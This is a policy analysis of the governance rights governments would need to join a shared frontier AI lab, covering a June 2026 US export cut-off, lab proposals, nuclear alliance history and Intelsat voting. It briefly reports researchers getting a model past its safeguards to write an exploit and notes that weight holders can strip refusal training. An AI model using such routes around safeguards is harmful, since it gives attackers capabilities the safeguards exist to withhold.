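# The Governance Rights Countries Would Need in Order to Forgo a National Frontier AI Lab

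## What is a shared frontier lab, and what would its members give up?

A shared frontier lab is a laboratory that several governments own or oversee together and that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. Its members would pool money, chips and staff, and each would forgo a national programme, which means promising not to train such models outside the shared lab.

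Members would give up the most by promising not to build their own frontier lab. After a few years of keeping that promise, a government would have no experienced team or large training cluster to fall back on if the other members turned against it. Before signing, it therefore needs to know what it could vote on and block, and whether it could keep using the models after a dispute. This is less of a concern for the host state, the member where the lab's main data centres or headquarters are located, than for the partners, the other governments in the project.

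### Models, weights and computing power

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To train one, developers run huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and a program keeps changing the numbers until the network performs well. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or work from it. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model, so a company with hundreds of millions of users needs a great deal of hardware that a pure research project does not.

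Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because anyone who knows the type of chip, the number of chips and how long they ran can estimate it. The figure of 10^27 FLOP, a one followed by 27 zeros, matters for everything that follows. If each chip manages 10^15 useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips reaches that total in about 116 days.

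A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. Most customers have only API access, which means that they send requests over a network while the owner keeps the weights. For example, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two June 2026 releases from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, sits behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic made it available only to a small number of trusted partners. A government or a thief with the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

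Export controls require a government licence before certain goods or technologies go to foreigners. Under US rules, even letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export".

### The access cut-off of June 2026

Dependence on another state's models was an abstract worry until June 2026, when the US government applied this legal tool to a model that organisations in allied countries were already using.

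In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not sell it openly. Under the scheme, called Project Glasswing, the partners were to scan and repair their own code. On 2 June, Anthropic announced access for roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided that each met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*; date from SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

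The Financial Times also reported in June that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access to Anthropic's Mythos model. But according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), ENISA got the model only in September, after months of argument over the type and scope of the access Anthropic had offered in late May.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government directed it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.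 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The trigger was a domestic finding by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, later tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, but nobody seems to have claimed that foreign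 users had done anything in particular. The government wanted to stop a model and used the authority it had available, which distinguishes people by nationality.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point. Bloomberg found that ENISA still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1 in September, and neither did Britain's AI Safety Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original.

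The outage was short, and substitutes existed for nearly everything the public model did, but the political lesson was harsher than the practical damage. In *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay from the days right after the order, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that the United States had cut off its allies without seriously considering them at all. If he is right, a good relationship with Washington would not have helped, because nobody there was weighing it. Leicht wrote before the controls were lifted, and he warned against overreacting. Later events partly support his argument about allies, since American organisations got the stronger model back first and access for foreign ones took longer to resolve.

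The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. A shared lab on American soil could presumably receive the same kind of order, and researchers on loan from partner governments would then lose access to a model they had helped build. A partner would need a treaty right that binds the host's export authorities, because contributing money and staff would not protect it from this.

### The main proposals

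Proposals for a shared lab fall into two families, depending on whether the United States is inside.

The most detailed American-led version is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", set out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. The name refers to Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global satellite communications network, and to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful human task more cheaply than people can. MacAskill names nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. Other governments and large companies could buy in later, but the companies would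 get no vote. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that likelier. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

MacAskill proposes that members invest in proportion to their equity, of which the United States would hold just over half, but he does not give a budget. The sums would be enormous, because he wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. He presents the proposal as unfinished work on a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he expects many specifics to be wrong. It is useful to governments because it includes a draft treaty, so they can check what a member would be signing.

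Haydn Belfield had proposed a US-led partnership with allied states six months earlier, in July 2025. It would be a public-private venture in which governments and companies carry out frontier training runs together. As in MacAskill's plan, a partner would join the strongest programme but would most need protection from that programme's strongest member.

In November 2025, researchers published a blueprint in Oxford for "bridge powers," their term for states other than the United States and China that could not build frontier models alone but might do so by pooling their resources. A partner in such a group would face different risks, because no member would start with an overwhelming lead over the rest but the group as a whole would start behind the frontier.

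Leicht estimates in a June 2026 essay that a lab in that second family would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Its core members would probably be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, since he doubts that they would risk their ties with Washington. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights. No single state would lead. An entity structured like a private company would run the research across several cities, and each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it.

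Most of the money would go to hardware. Leicht estimates that the project needs about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts, at $275–300 billion including data centres. This is about as much computing power as one major American lab has on order. The project would need less computing power for inference, since it would have few customers at first, but more for experiments and for running its own coding agents. Staff would cost $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go to keeping the support of voters and host regions, which Leicht calls a package of bribes. With the smaller items (buying existing AI companies, renting chips in the meantime, energy, foreign AI agents), his figures total $486–511 billion. He says he is no expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

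He also does not recommend the project, at least not now. He still prefers deals for access to American models, and would reserve it for "extraordinary circumstances of geopolitical need". He insists that a cheaper version makes no sense. A lab that trails the frontier by some months is of little use if the United States withholds its best models, and if it does not, importing them is cheaper.

The phrase "Airbus for AI" comes up in discussions of both families. Airbus is the aircraft maker that European governments built up by combining national firms, and the comparison usually means a lab that can rival American ones. MacAskill mentions an "Airbus for AGI" as something other democracies could threaten to build to win better terms from Washington. Leicht borrows the ownership model, in which the public carries the early risk and owns the resulting company.

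### What the promise would cover

In MacAskill's summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. His draft treaty is looser. It would let a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the organisation approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. Members could train any model below that limit, and the treaty places no general limit on inference. The organisation could also move the training limit as algorithms improve, so members would sign without knowing how much it would eventually restrict them.

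Who approves training runs matters when one member holds most of the votes. If that member were the United States, a partner's run could need American consent, while an American run would in effect need no other member's consent.

To be in "good standing," a non-member must verifiably not have trained above the limit without permission, and must not have attacked members. It then gets a share of the profits, API access to some of the models and a commitment that members will not use AI against its sovereignty, but unlike members it does not get the right to buy frontier chips. A country that refuses these conditions loses all AI-related trade. A government facing this treaty would therefore be choosing between giving up national training with a vote, giving it up without one, and keeping it but losing that trade.

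The sacrifice in Leicht's plan is more material than legal. The project would absorb national AI companies such as France's Mistral, with little regard for their existing structure. Governments would take their public supercomputers away from the academics who now use them. Members would commit most of their funding, talent and infrastructure in advance, and a country that left early could not recover its contribution and would lose its stake. Members would also use up their best leverage. To stop Washington from blocking Nvidia's sales, they would threaten to withhold things that American AI needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, and they could not then use the same threat to negotiate access.

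In return for all this, a partner would have to settle six things:

1. **Votes.** How much each member's vote weighs, and whether the weight follows money, population or something else.
2. **Vetoes.** Which decisions a partner, or a few partners together, could block.
3. **Custody of the weights.** Whether one state holds them, every member holds a copy, or several members hold parts of a key, as MacAskill suggests.
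4. **Access.** What members may use the models for, through what channel, and who could cut them off.
5. **Data centres.** Where they stand, and who can switch them off.
6. **Exit.** What a member may keep at home in the meantime, and what it takes along if it leaves.

A right that reassures a partner can also make the lab more dangerous. A full copy of the weights in each of nine capitals would have made the June outage harmless to all of them. But it would also give thieves nine places to break into instead of one, and leave each government free to run the model without safeguards, even for weapons work. MacAskill himself lists the difficulty of keeping secrets among more actors as a drawback of any international project.

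### What governments have done

Since June, governments have moved mostly towards oversight. On 21 September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed a joint statement, which the Finnish presidency published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such a body would inspect labs run by others. The signatories do not propose to build a shared lab or ask any government to forgo national training.

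The statement is not binding and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Of MacAskill's nine proposed founders, only Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands signed. Leicht's proposed core is better represented, but a European frontier lab without France is hard to imagine.

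The follow-up was modest. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), a comment from October, described the statement as "just a call to action". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had used his UN speech to commit his country to leading on a global agreement. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, came closer to the idea of a shared lab when he called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, but a call for coalitions does not provide a budget or a site. In November Norway announced that frontier AI safety would be its priority as chair of Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. The region's ministers also adopted a statement on digital sovereignty that addresses overreliance on a few providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

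None of these steps creates a shared frontier lab or commits a government to joining one. Governments may be discussing more than this in private, and a second cut-off like the one in June could quickly change the politics.

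## When does a government prefer a shared programme to its own?

A shared lab should give each member better models for less money than it could build alone. But a member gets that benefit only if the others keep their word, while a national programme stays with the government that paid for it. The choice therefore depends on how likely the other members are to keep their word.

Call *p* the chance that the others honour the rights they promised. *S* is what the shared lab's models are worth to the partner if they do, and *c* is the partner's share of the cost. *L* is the damage if they cut it off. A national programme would be worth *N* and cost *d*. The partner should join if

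*p* × *S* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *N* − *d*

The cost *c* stands alone because the partner pays it whether or not the others keep their promises.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the shared lab is worth 100 to a partner and costs it 10, while a national programme is worth 60 and costs 50, for a net value of 10. If a cut-off did no damage beyond the loss of the models, the partner would prefer the shared lab when 100*p* − 10 > 10, or *p* > 0.2. It could rationally join even if it expected a 75% chance of being cut off. Now suppose that a cut-off also does damage worth 80, because hospitals, banks and defence agencies have built their work around the models and the country no longer has a team that could build replacements. The condition becomes 180*p* − 90 > 10, so *p* must exceed 0.56.

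A partner can therefore ask for rights that make a betrayal less likely, which raises *p*, and for rights that limit the damage from one. If terms for leaving cut the damage from 80 to 40, the partner needs a *p* of only 0.43, so good exit terms can partly make up for a lack of trust.

A *p* of 0.56 sounds modest, but it covers the whole life of the bargain. Over ten years, it allows a risk of betrayal of just under 6% a year, if every year carries the same risk. (This is crude, since a partner that loses its rights in year nine has had eight good years.)

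Few governments have a national option worth 60. In 2025, American companies planned to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Oxford proposal for bridge powers. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. The European Union's programme of AI "gigafactories" amounts to €20 billion, according to *Capability club* (2026), a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. If the national programme is hopeless, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero at best, but in the example *p* must still exceed 0.5 because of the damage a cut-off would do.

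A test that counts all the damage from losing access to a shared programme's models is too strict for some countries. A government that already runs its economy on American models could lose access to them even if it never joined, so it should count only the extra damage that membership would add. This probably explains why such a government would accept weaker rights than France would.

The leading state can also lower the right-hand side. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) pairs a US-led partnership with an agreement under which only countries with internationally certified regulation could import the best chips. Such a rule would make a national programme more expensive or impossible, so partners would join at a lower *p* without being any safer. A government that joins because it has lost its alternatives has the greatest need for strong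 rights but the least bargaining power to get them.

### Why the leading state's promise is hard to believe

Partners have to guess *p* for a state that will be much stronger when it is tempted to break its promise than it was when it signed. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. A state can make a promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later, and because its partners can foresee this, the promise does not reassure them.

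Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at signing the leading state would gain 20 by cutting off a partner and lose 50, because it still needs the partner's money, engineers and chip-making equipment. Five years later the models are far more valuable, and exclusive control of them is worth 70. The leading state would now lose only 30, because the partner's money has already gone into the buildings and its best researchers have moved. The leading state meant its promise when it signed, but it would now do better to break it.

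*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme version of this problem: whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper identifies two difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because new people take office and because people change once great power comes within reach, so a partner could judge the current American president correctly and still be wrong about *p*.

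Patell and Guest then consider how a state can make its promises credible, and most of the methods fail. Spending a lot of money upfront proves little, because a state that planned to exploit its position later would pay the same sum to reassure others. A commitment to future payments has the same flaw. Public promises do better, since the state's reputation suffers only if it breaks them. But American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreigners, particularly when the United States gains from it, and a dominant state may stop caring what other governments think. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about escrow, in which a state deposits assets that it gets back only if it behaves, though they admit that this has little precedent and that the deposit might have to be enormous. The surest method is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes betrayal physically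 difficult or impossible.

Patell and Guest wrote about adversaries, and their argument applies differently to partners. A leading state usually gains less by cutting off an ally's access than by dominating a rival, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it. But they also take some comfort from the idea that an adversary may need reassurance only until it catches up. That doesn't apply to a partner that has forgone its own programme, because it is not catching up.

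*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, argues, more pessimistically, that no realistic commitment can change what states stand to gain or lose when their survival is at stake. That seems too strong for a shared lab, where most disputes would not threaten a state's survival, but it is a fair warning about the worst case.

Britain had a similar experience as the biggest partner of the United States in the Second World War and in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) recounts that the Americans still withheld major atomic secrets from the British, and that in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted other countries' access to American nuclear information. Britain then built its own bomb, but unlike France, which did not rely on such a partnership, it still needs American technological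 support to maintain its weapons.

### What allies did about the bomb

Nuclear weapons offer the best historical record of states giving up a powerful technology in return for a promise. The United States promised to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and wanted them not to build their own.

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) finds that security guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. It draws on statistical tests across many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing the journal issue in which the article appeared, explain that this kind of research measures whether a state explores, pursues, acquires or possesses nuclear weapons. The issue also included improved data on which states held guarantees.

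Reiter (2013), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, separated three security commitments that usually come together. He found strong evidence that an ally's motives for building a bomb weaken when its protector stations nuclear weapons abroad, but only very limited evidence that alliances have this effect and none that stationing troops abroad does. He also points out that a threatened state may turn down the more tangible commitments, because foreign nuclear weapons on its soil could drag it into a war it wants to avoid.

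Scholars disagree about which hardware reassures allies, which complicates a simple reading of these results, that allies believe in hardware and discount treaties. Lanoszka argues from his case studies that allies care more about American troops than about American nuclear weapons on their territory. In 1977, for example, South Korea had a treaty and American tactical nuclear weapons, but President Carter had campaigned on withdrawing the ground troops. The Koreans stopped believing in the American guarantee, although it had not formally changed. A South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella" that Japan had, which the ambassador thought nonsensical because South Korea already had one. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal.

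Research published by the London School of Economics (2014) found that public alliance commitments did more to prevent attacks than nuclear forces deployed abroad. This need not contradict Reiter, because the finding is about deterring enemies, not reassuring allies. An enemy may hold back when there is a fair chance that the guarantee is real, while an ally wants to be nearly sure. Like the ally, a partner in a shared lab would want to be nearly sure of the guarantees it relies on.

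The guarantees helped overall, but 12 of 27 American clients still explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War while under American protection, according to a count from Gerzhoy's work cited in Miller (2016), *Article Review 50*. They included countries with American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil, such as South Korea and West Germany. All of these figures are hard to interpret because the states that most need a guarantee often have the best reason to want a bomb.

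Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, used primary documents and the work of historians to study West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969. He argues that an insecure ally can never fully trust its protector's future intentions, however strong the present commitment, and so wants its own weapon as well as the guarantee. To stop the ally from getting one, the protector has to threaten to withdraw its military protection and promise to maintain that protection if the ally complies. The threat works if the ally depends heavily enough on the protector. In Gerzhoy's account, West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because of this mixture of American pressure and assurances.

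Lanoszka has a good objection to the idea that threats of abandonment keep allies from building the bomb. If fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, it is unclear why threatening abandonment would change its mind. He thinks that economic and technological leverage works better, and that American pressure gets too much credit in general. On either account, an ally that stayed non-nuclear may have trusted the security guarantee or may have had no choice, and data on which countries built a bomb cannot distinguish the two. A partner could likewise stay in a shared lab for years without thinking its rights were adequate.

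### The jointly owned fleet that NATO dropped

The United States once offered its NATO allies a share in nuclear weapons through the Multilateral Force, which American officials first proposed in 1960 and the Kennedy administration developed. It was to be a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles. The participating countries would own and pay for the fleet together, and each ship would have a crew of several nationalities. West Germany was the keenest European supporter, although the United States would have kept a veto over firing and West Germany could not have used the missiles on its own.

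France was hostile to the project, Britain proposed an alternative, and the Soviet Union objected to anything that brought Germans closer to control of nuclear weapons. In late 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree. The project was never formally cancelled, and Lahti, in a dissertation on American nuclear policy in this period, calls its end a "silent abandonment".

In 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, whose members discuss nuclear strategy, deployments and how the alliance would consult before using nuclear weapons. Members gained information and influence over plans, but the United States kept ownership of its warheads and the decision to fire them.

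Miller's review of Gerzhoy's article notes that dropping the fleet seems to have played a critical role in undermining American assurances and led Bonn to consider acquiring nuclear weapons again. Miller concludes that the promise of multilateral control had been crucial to reassuring the Germans, alongside troops and consultation, and he criticises Gerzhoy for never specifying how much of each was needed. By the mid-1960s West German soldiers already had physical access to American warheads under dual-key arrangements, but this had not ended Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons.

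Consultation did not settle the matter quickly either. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, describes a long and bitter West German debate over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, feared that the country would be "boxed in". Bonn signed only after the September 1969 election made Willy Brandt, who favoured the treaty, chancellor. By then the planning group was almost three years old. The group alone does not explain Germany's restraint, since American troops stayed, American pressure continued and the government changed.

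The bargain has held for more than half a century, but doubts remain. Payne reports that a brigadier general at the German armed forces' leadership academy recently called for German tactical nuclear weapons, and that the public was evenly split in one survey on whether the country needs its own nuclear weapons. Majorities in other surveys still oppose them, and Payne doubts that Germany will leave the treaty under present conditions.

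### How much of this applies to AI

The history supports a few modest conclusions about a shared lab. Promises reduce the demand for a national programme but don't eliminate it. Partners pay attention to visible assets, such as troops or warheads, and to signs that the leading state may remove them. Offering joint ownership and then withdrawing it can apparently leave a partner more nervous than before, although the evidence comes from one country in one decade.

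Past cases are not enough to estimate how likely a leading state is to keep its promise to share frontier AI. No state has ever forgone frontier AI under a treaty, and the nuclear cases are few and not independent of one another. Nuclear guarantees also work differently from a shared lab. West Germany relied on a guarantee against an attack that never came, and lost nothing from day to day by doing so. A partner in a shared lab would use the models every day, and the leading state could interrupt access over a trade dispute. Partners would therefore find out sooner whether the promise was good, but the leading state would have many more occasions to break it.

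A partner that kept a small national AI team as a hedge would also see that hedge lose value every month. A three-year-old AI model is close to worthless to a country that needs the best, whereas a bomb design from the 1960s would still frighten anyone today. West Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons but, as Lanoszka notes, kept the facilities to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and these remained useful as a hedge for decades.

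The leading state would also find it easier to block a partner's return to its own programme in AI than in nuclear technology. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Leicht, in an interview with the podcast host Reed (2026), expects that researchers whom Europe poached from American companies would work much more slowly without American coding agents, which now write much of the software in leading labs. Washington could restrict both the chips and the agents.

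### Two variables that decide whether any lab is worth it

So far the comparison has assumed that a government wants frontier models badly enough to pay for them somehow. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) treats this as an open question. The answer depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds: "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

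The premium matters most for the inequality, because both labs compete with the models a country can get cheaply. Suppose that free and inexpensive models are worth a net 50 to the partner in the earlier example. If the shared lab's models are only slightly better, worth 60 instead of 100, the partner pays 10 for an improvement of 10 and gains nothing by joining, even when *p* is 1. The national programme does much worse, since it costs 50 to produce models worth 60, a net value of only 10. In that case the government should spend its money on getting hospitals and firms to use the cheap models well.

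A lead of a few months matters more when products can be developed and made quickly. In the interview with Reed, Leicht considers a country that learns of a new material a few months after the Americans do. If a product takes 24 months to get off the production line, the delay hardly matters. With faster product cycles and automated factories, whoever starts first also gets test results first and uses them in the next design, so a constant lead of a few months could compound into a large advantage.

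Rapid progress and a large premium together produce Chokepoint World, in which one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The shared lab is most valuable in this world, but *p* is also likely to be lowest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the United States to have both the incentive and the capacity to restrict its best systems there, and they see the June 2026 cut-off as an early sign. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* gives a military reason for such restrictions, arguing that a government that regards advanced AI as a decisive weapon will guard it even from third parties. Because fast progress also drives the power shift, a partner would have to sign before the premium became obvious, while the leading state still needed its help.

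Governments do not know which scenario they face, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that their two variables, speed and the size of the gap, are not independent, since huge computing budgets may produce both speed and a wide gap. They recommend acquiring leverage at chokepoints in the AI supply chain, because it is valuable in almost every case. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, prefers a mixture of domestic models below the frontier and import deals with several suppliers. A shared lab has to be better than both a national lab and these cheaper strategies. A partner with supply-chain leverage can also use it to enforce the shared lab's promises, provided that it does not give up that leverage when it joins.

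### The four assurances

The terms of the inequality show what a partner would have to be sure of before it gave up its own programme.

The most obvious is continued access. The partner receives the 100 in the example only if it can use the models in practice, including during a quarrel with the leading state. The promise must also cover later models, because access to a model the lab has already replaced would protect very little.

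A partner also needs to know that nobody will use the lab against it. The inequality as written leaves this out, because a partner could keep perfect access while another member used the same models to break into its networks or prepare for a trade fight. The partner would have helped pay for those models, so the possible damage belongs in *L* too. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that specifies how a model should behave. But they note that anybody who holds the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests, so this promise would be hard to rely on if every member held a full copy.

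The host could also seize the lab. A cut-off deprives one partner of the models, but a host that took over the data centres, the weights and the staff would end the shared lab for all its partners and keep what they had paid for. Seizure is the most a host could gain by breaking its commitments, and that gain grows with every contribution the partners make. A legal claim to a share of the lab would be worth little if the host's police controlled the building and its courts heard the case.

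The last assurance a partner needs is that it could still build a programme of its own after leaving. At signing, a government compares the shared lab with the national programme it could build then. If it later leaves, it has to build whatever programme it still can, and the time this takes is its reconstitution time. Delay also raises the cost. Leicht expects a joint project without the United States to cost about $100 billion more for every six months of delay, so a two-year delay would add some $400 billion to his original estimate of $500 billion. A partner can shorten its reconstitution time by keeping engineers and computing power at home, but this makes it harder for the other members to tell whether it is insuring itself or preparing to cheat.

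## How should votes be divided among the members?

Most international organisations give their members votes, so a partner in a shared lab would probably ask for votes first. Votes are also one of the safer rights to grant, because a government can vote on a training run without holding the weights. A thief would gain little from the extra voters beyond their briefing papers, though these could still matter, since anyone who votes on releasing a model has to know what it can do and how well its safeguards work. How much a vote protects a partner depends on the rules for counting votes.

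### The basic rules

Under the simplest rule, each state has one vote and a majority wins. Belfield notes that the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, decides this way. In a lab with MacAskill's nine founders, any five others could overrule the United States, which would be paying just over half the bill. Under consensus, every state has to agree. That would protect each partner from decisions it dislikes, but it would also let any one member stop the lab from fixing a dangerous model.

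Organisations that handle a lot of money often weight votes. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank give each member some equal votes and add more according to what it pays in. Under a double majority, a proposal must win both a weighted vote and a count of states, which prevents many small states from overruling the largest payer and the largest payer from pushing a decision through alone.

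A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose that three states hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a simple majority decides. Any two of them can win together, so the state with 2 votes has as much power as either of the others. If the votes are 52, 46 and 2 instead, the largest state decides every vote alone, and the other two have no power although they hold nearly half the votes. Voting theorists measure a member's power by counting how many of the possible groupings of the other members would lose without its votes and win with them.

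### How Intelsat divided its votes

No other member of the satellite consortium Intelsat could match the United States' technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they couldn't, and negotiated as a bloc for the best deal available. The United States kept the talks away from the United Nations, partly because it wanted weighted votes and expected developing countries to prefer one vote per country. It also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

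The governments signed interim arrangements in August 1964. Each member's votes equalled its quota, its percentage share of the system's cost. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. The United States was already the largest user, and it also got credit for domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought puts the American share at 60.1% at the start, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but the two figures are slightly inconsistent. Newcomers could take at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room for them. Reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, which is less than half. A starting share of about 61% gives the stated minimum, so the calculations below use 61%.

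The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required members to try for unanimity and vote only if they failed. An ordinary decision then needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had on its own. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite and the budget, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held.

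With an American share of 61, that threshold was 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes, so they could pass nothing important without the United States. The United States needed 12.5 of those 39 votes, a little under a third. The partners' veto was therefore weak, since blocking a decision took more than two-thirds of the non-American votes.

For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5, so the Americans could eventually go ahead without any European votes, though not without some allied support.

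The formula is relevant to a shared lab because its threshold moved with the largest vote, so the leading member could never reach it alone, however large its share became. If the American share had dropped to 43.75%, the other members would have had the 56.25 votes needed to pass an important decision without the United States, but the cap on newcomers prevented the share from falling that far.

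Even for ordinary business, the quorum was 8.5 votes more than the largest member held. The Americans could not hold a meeting alone, and partners with about four-fifths of the other votes could have stopped all business by staying away.

In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The voting rules may have hardly mattered, or everybody may have known how a vote would turn out and bargained accordingly. The second explanation seems likelier, given how carefully both sides had haggled over a few percentage points.

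### Why the United States gave up its majority

The 1964 agreement required its members to replace it with permanent arrangements. Their committee had to report on these within a year after the global system began operating, and no later than 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The new arrangements had to give every party a chance to contribute to general policy.

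Negotiations ran from February 1969 to May 1971, and the final text was based on a compromise from Japan and Australia. The new rules took effect in February 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the satellites. Comsat, the private company that the US government had created to manage the system, lost that role after a transition that ended in 1979. Each member state had one vote in a new assembly.

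Under the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), each member's investment share matched its percentage of all use of the satellites, and a member that did not use them still kept a minimum share.

The United States promised to renegotiate in order to get a quick and favourable deal in 1964. Forethought argues that it cared most about the early decisions. It wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which could serve developing countries with simple ground stations, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system mainly for the rich world. Once the Americans had won that argument, later influence mattered less to them. All parties also expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans would have had a stronger bargaining position later anyway.

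The American negotiators, though, wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, and the 1964 agreement helped them because it stayed in force until a replacement took effect. The members had aimed to replace it by 1 January 1970 and missed that date by three years. The other members could not impose a new agreement without the United States, because it needed the approval of two-thirds of the member states, holding two-thirds of the quotas, and the United States held more than half the quotas.

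Forethought concedes that if American dominance grows with time, the United States may be less willing to make the same trade of later influence for early control over AI. The commitment problem described earlier is another reason to expect reluctance, since the leading state would be giving up votes just as they became more valuable.

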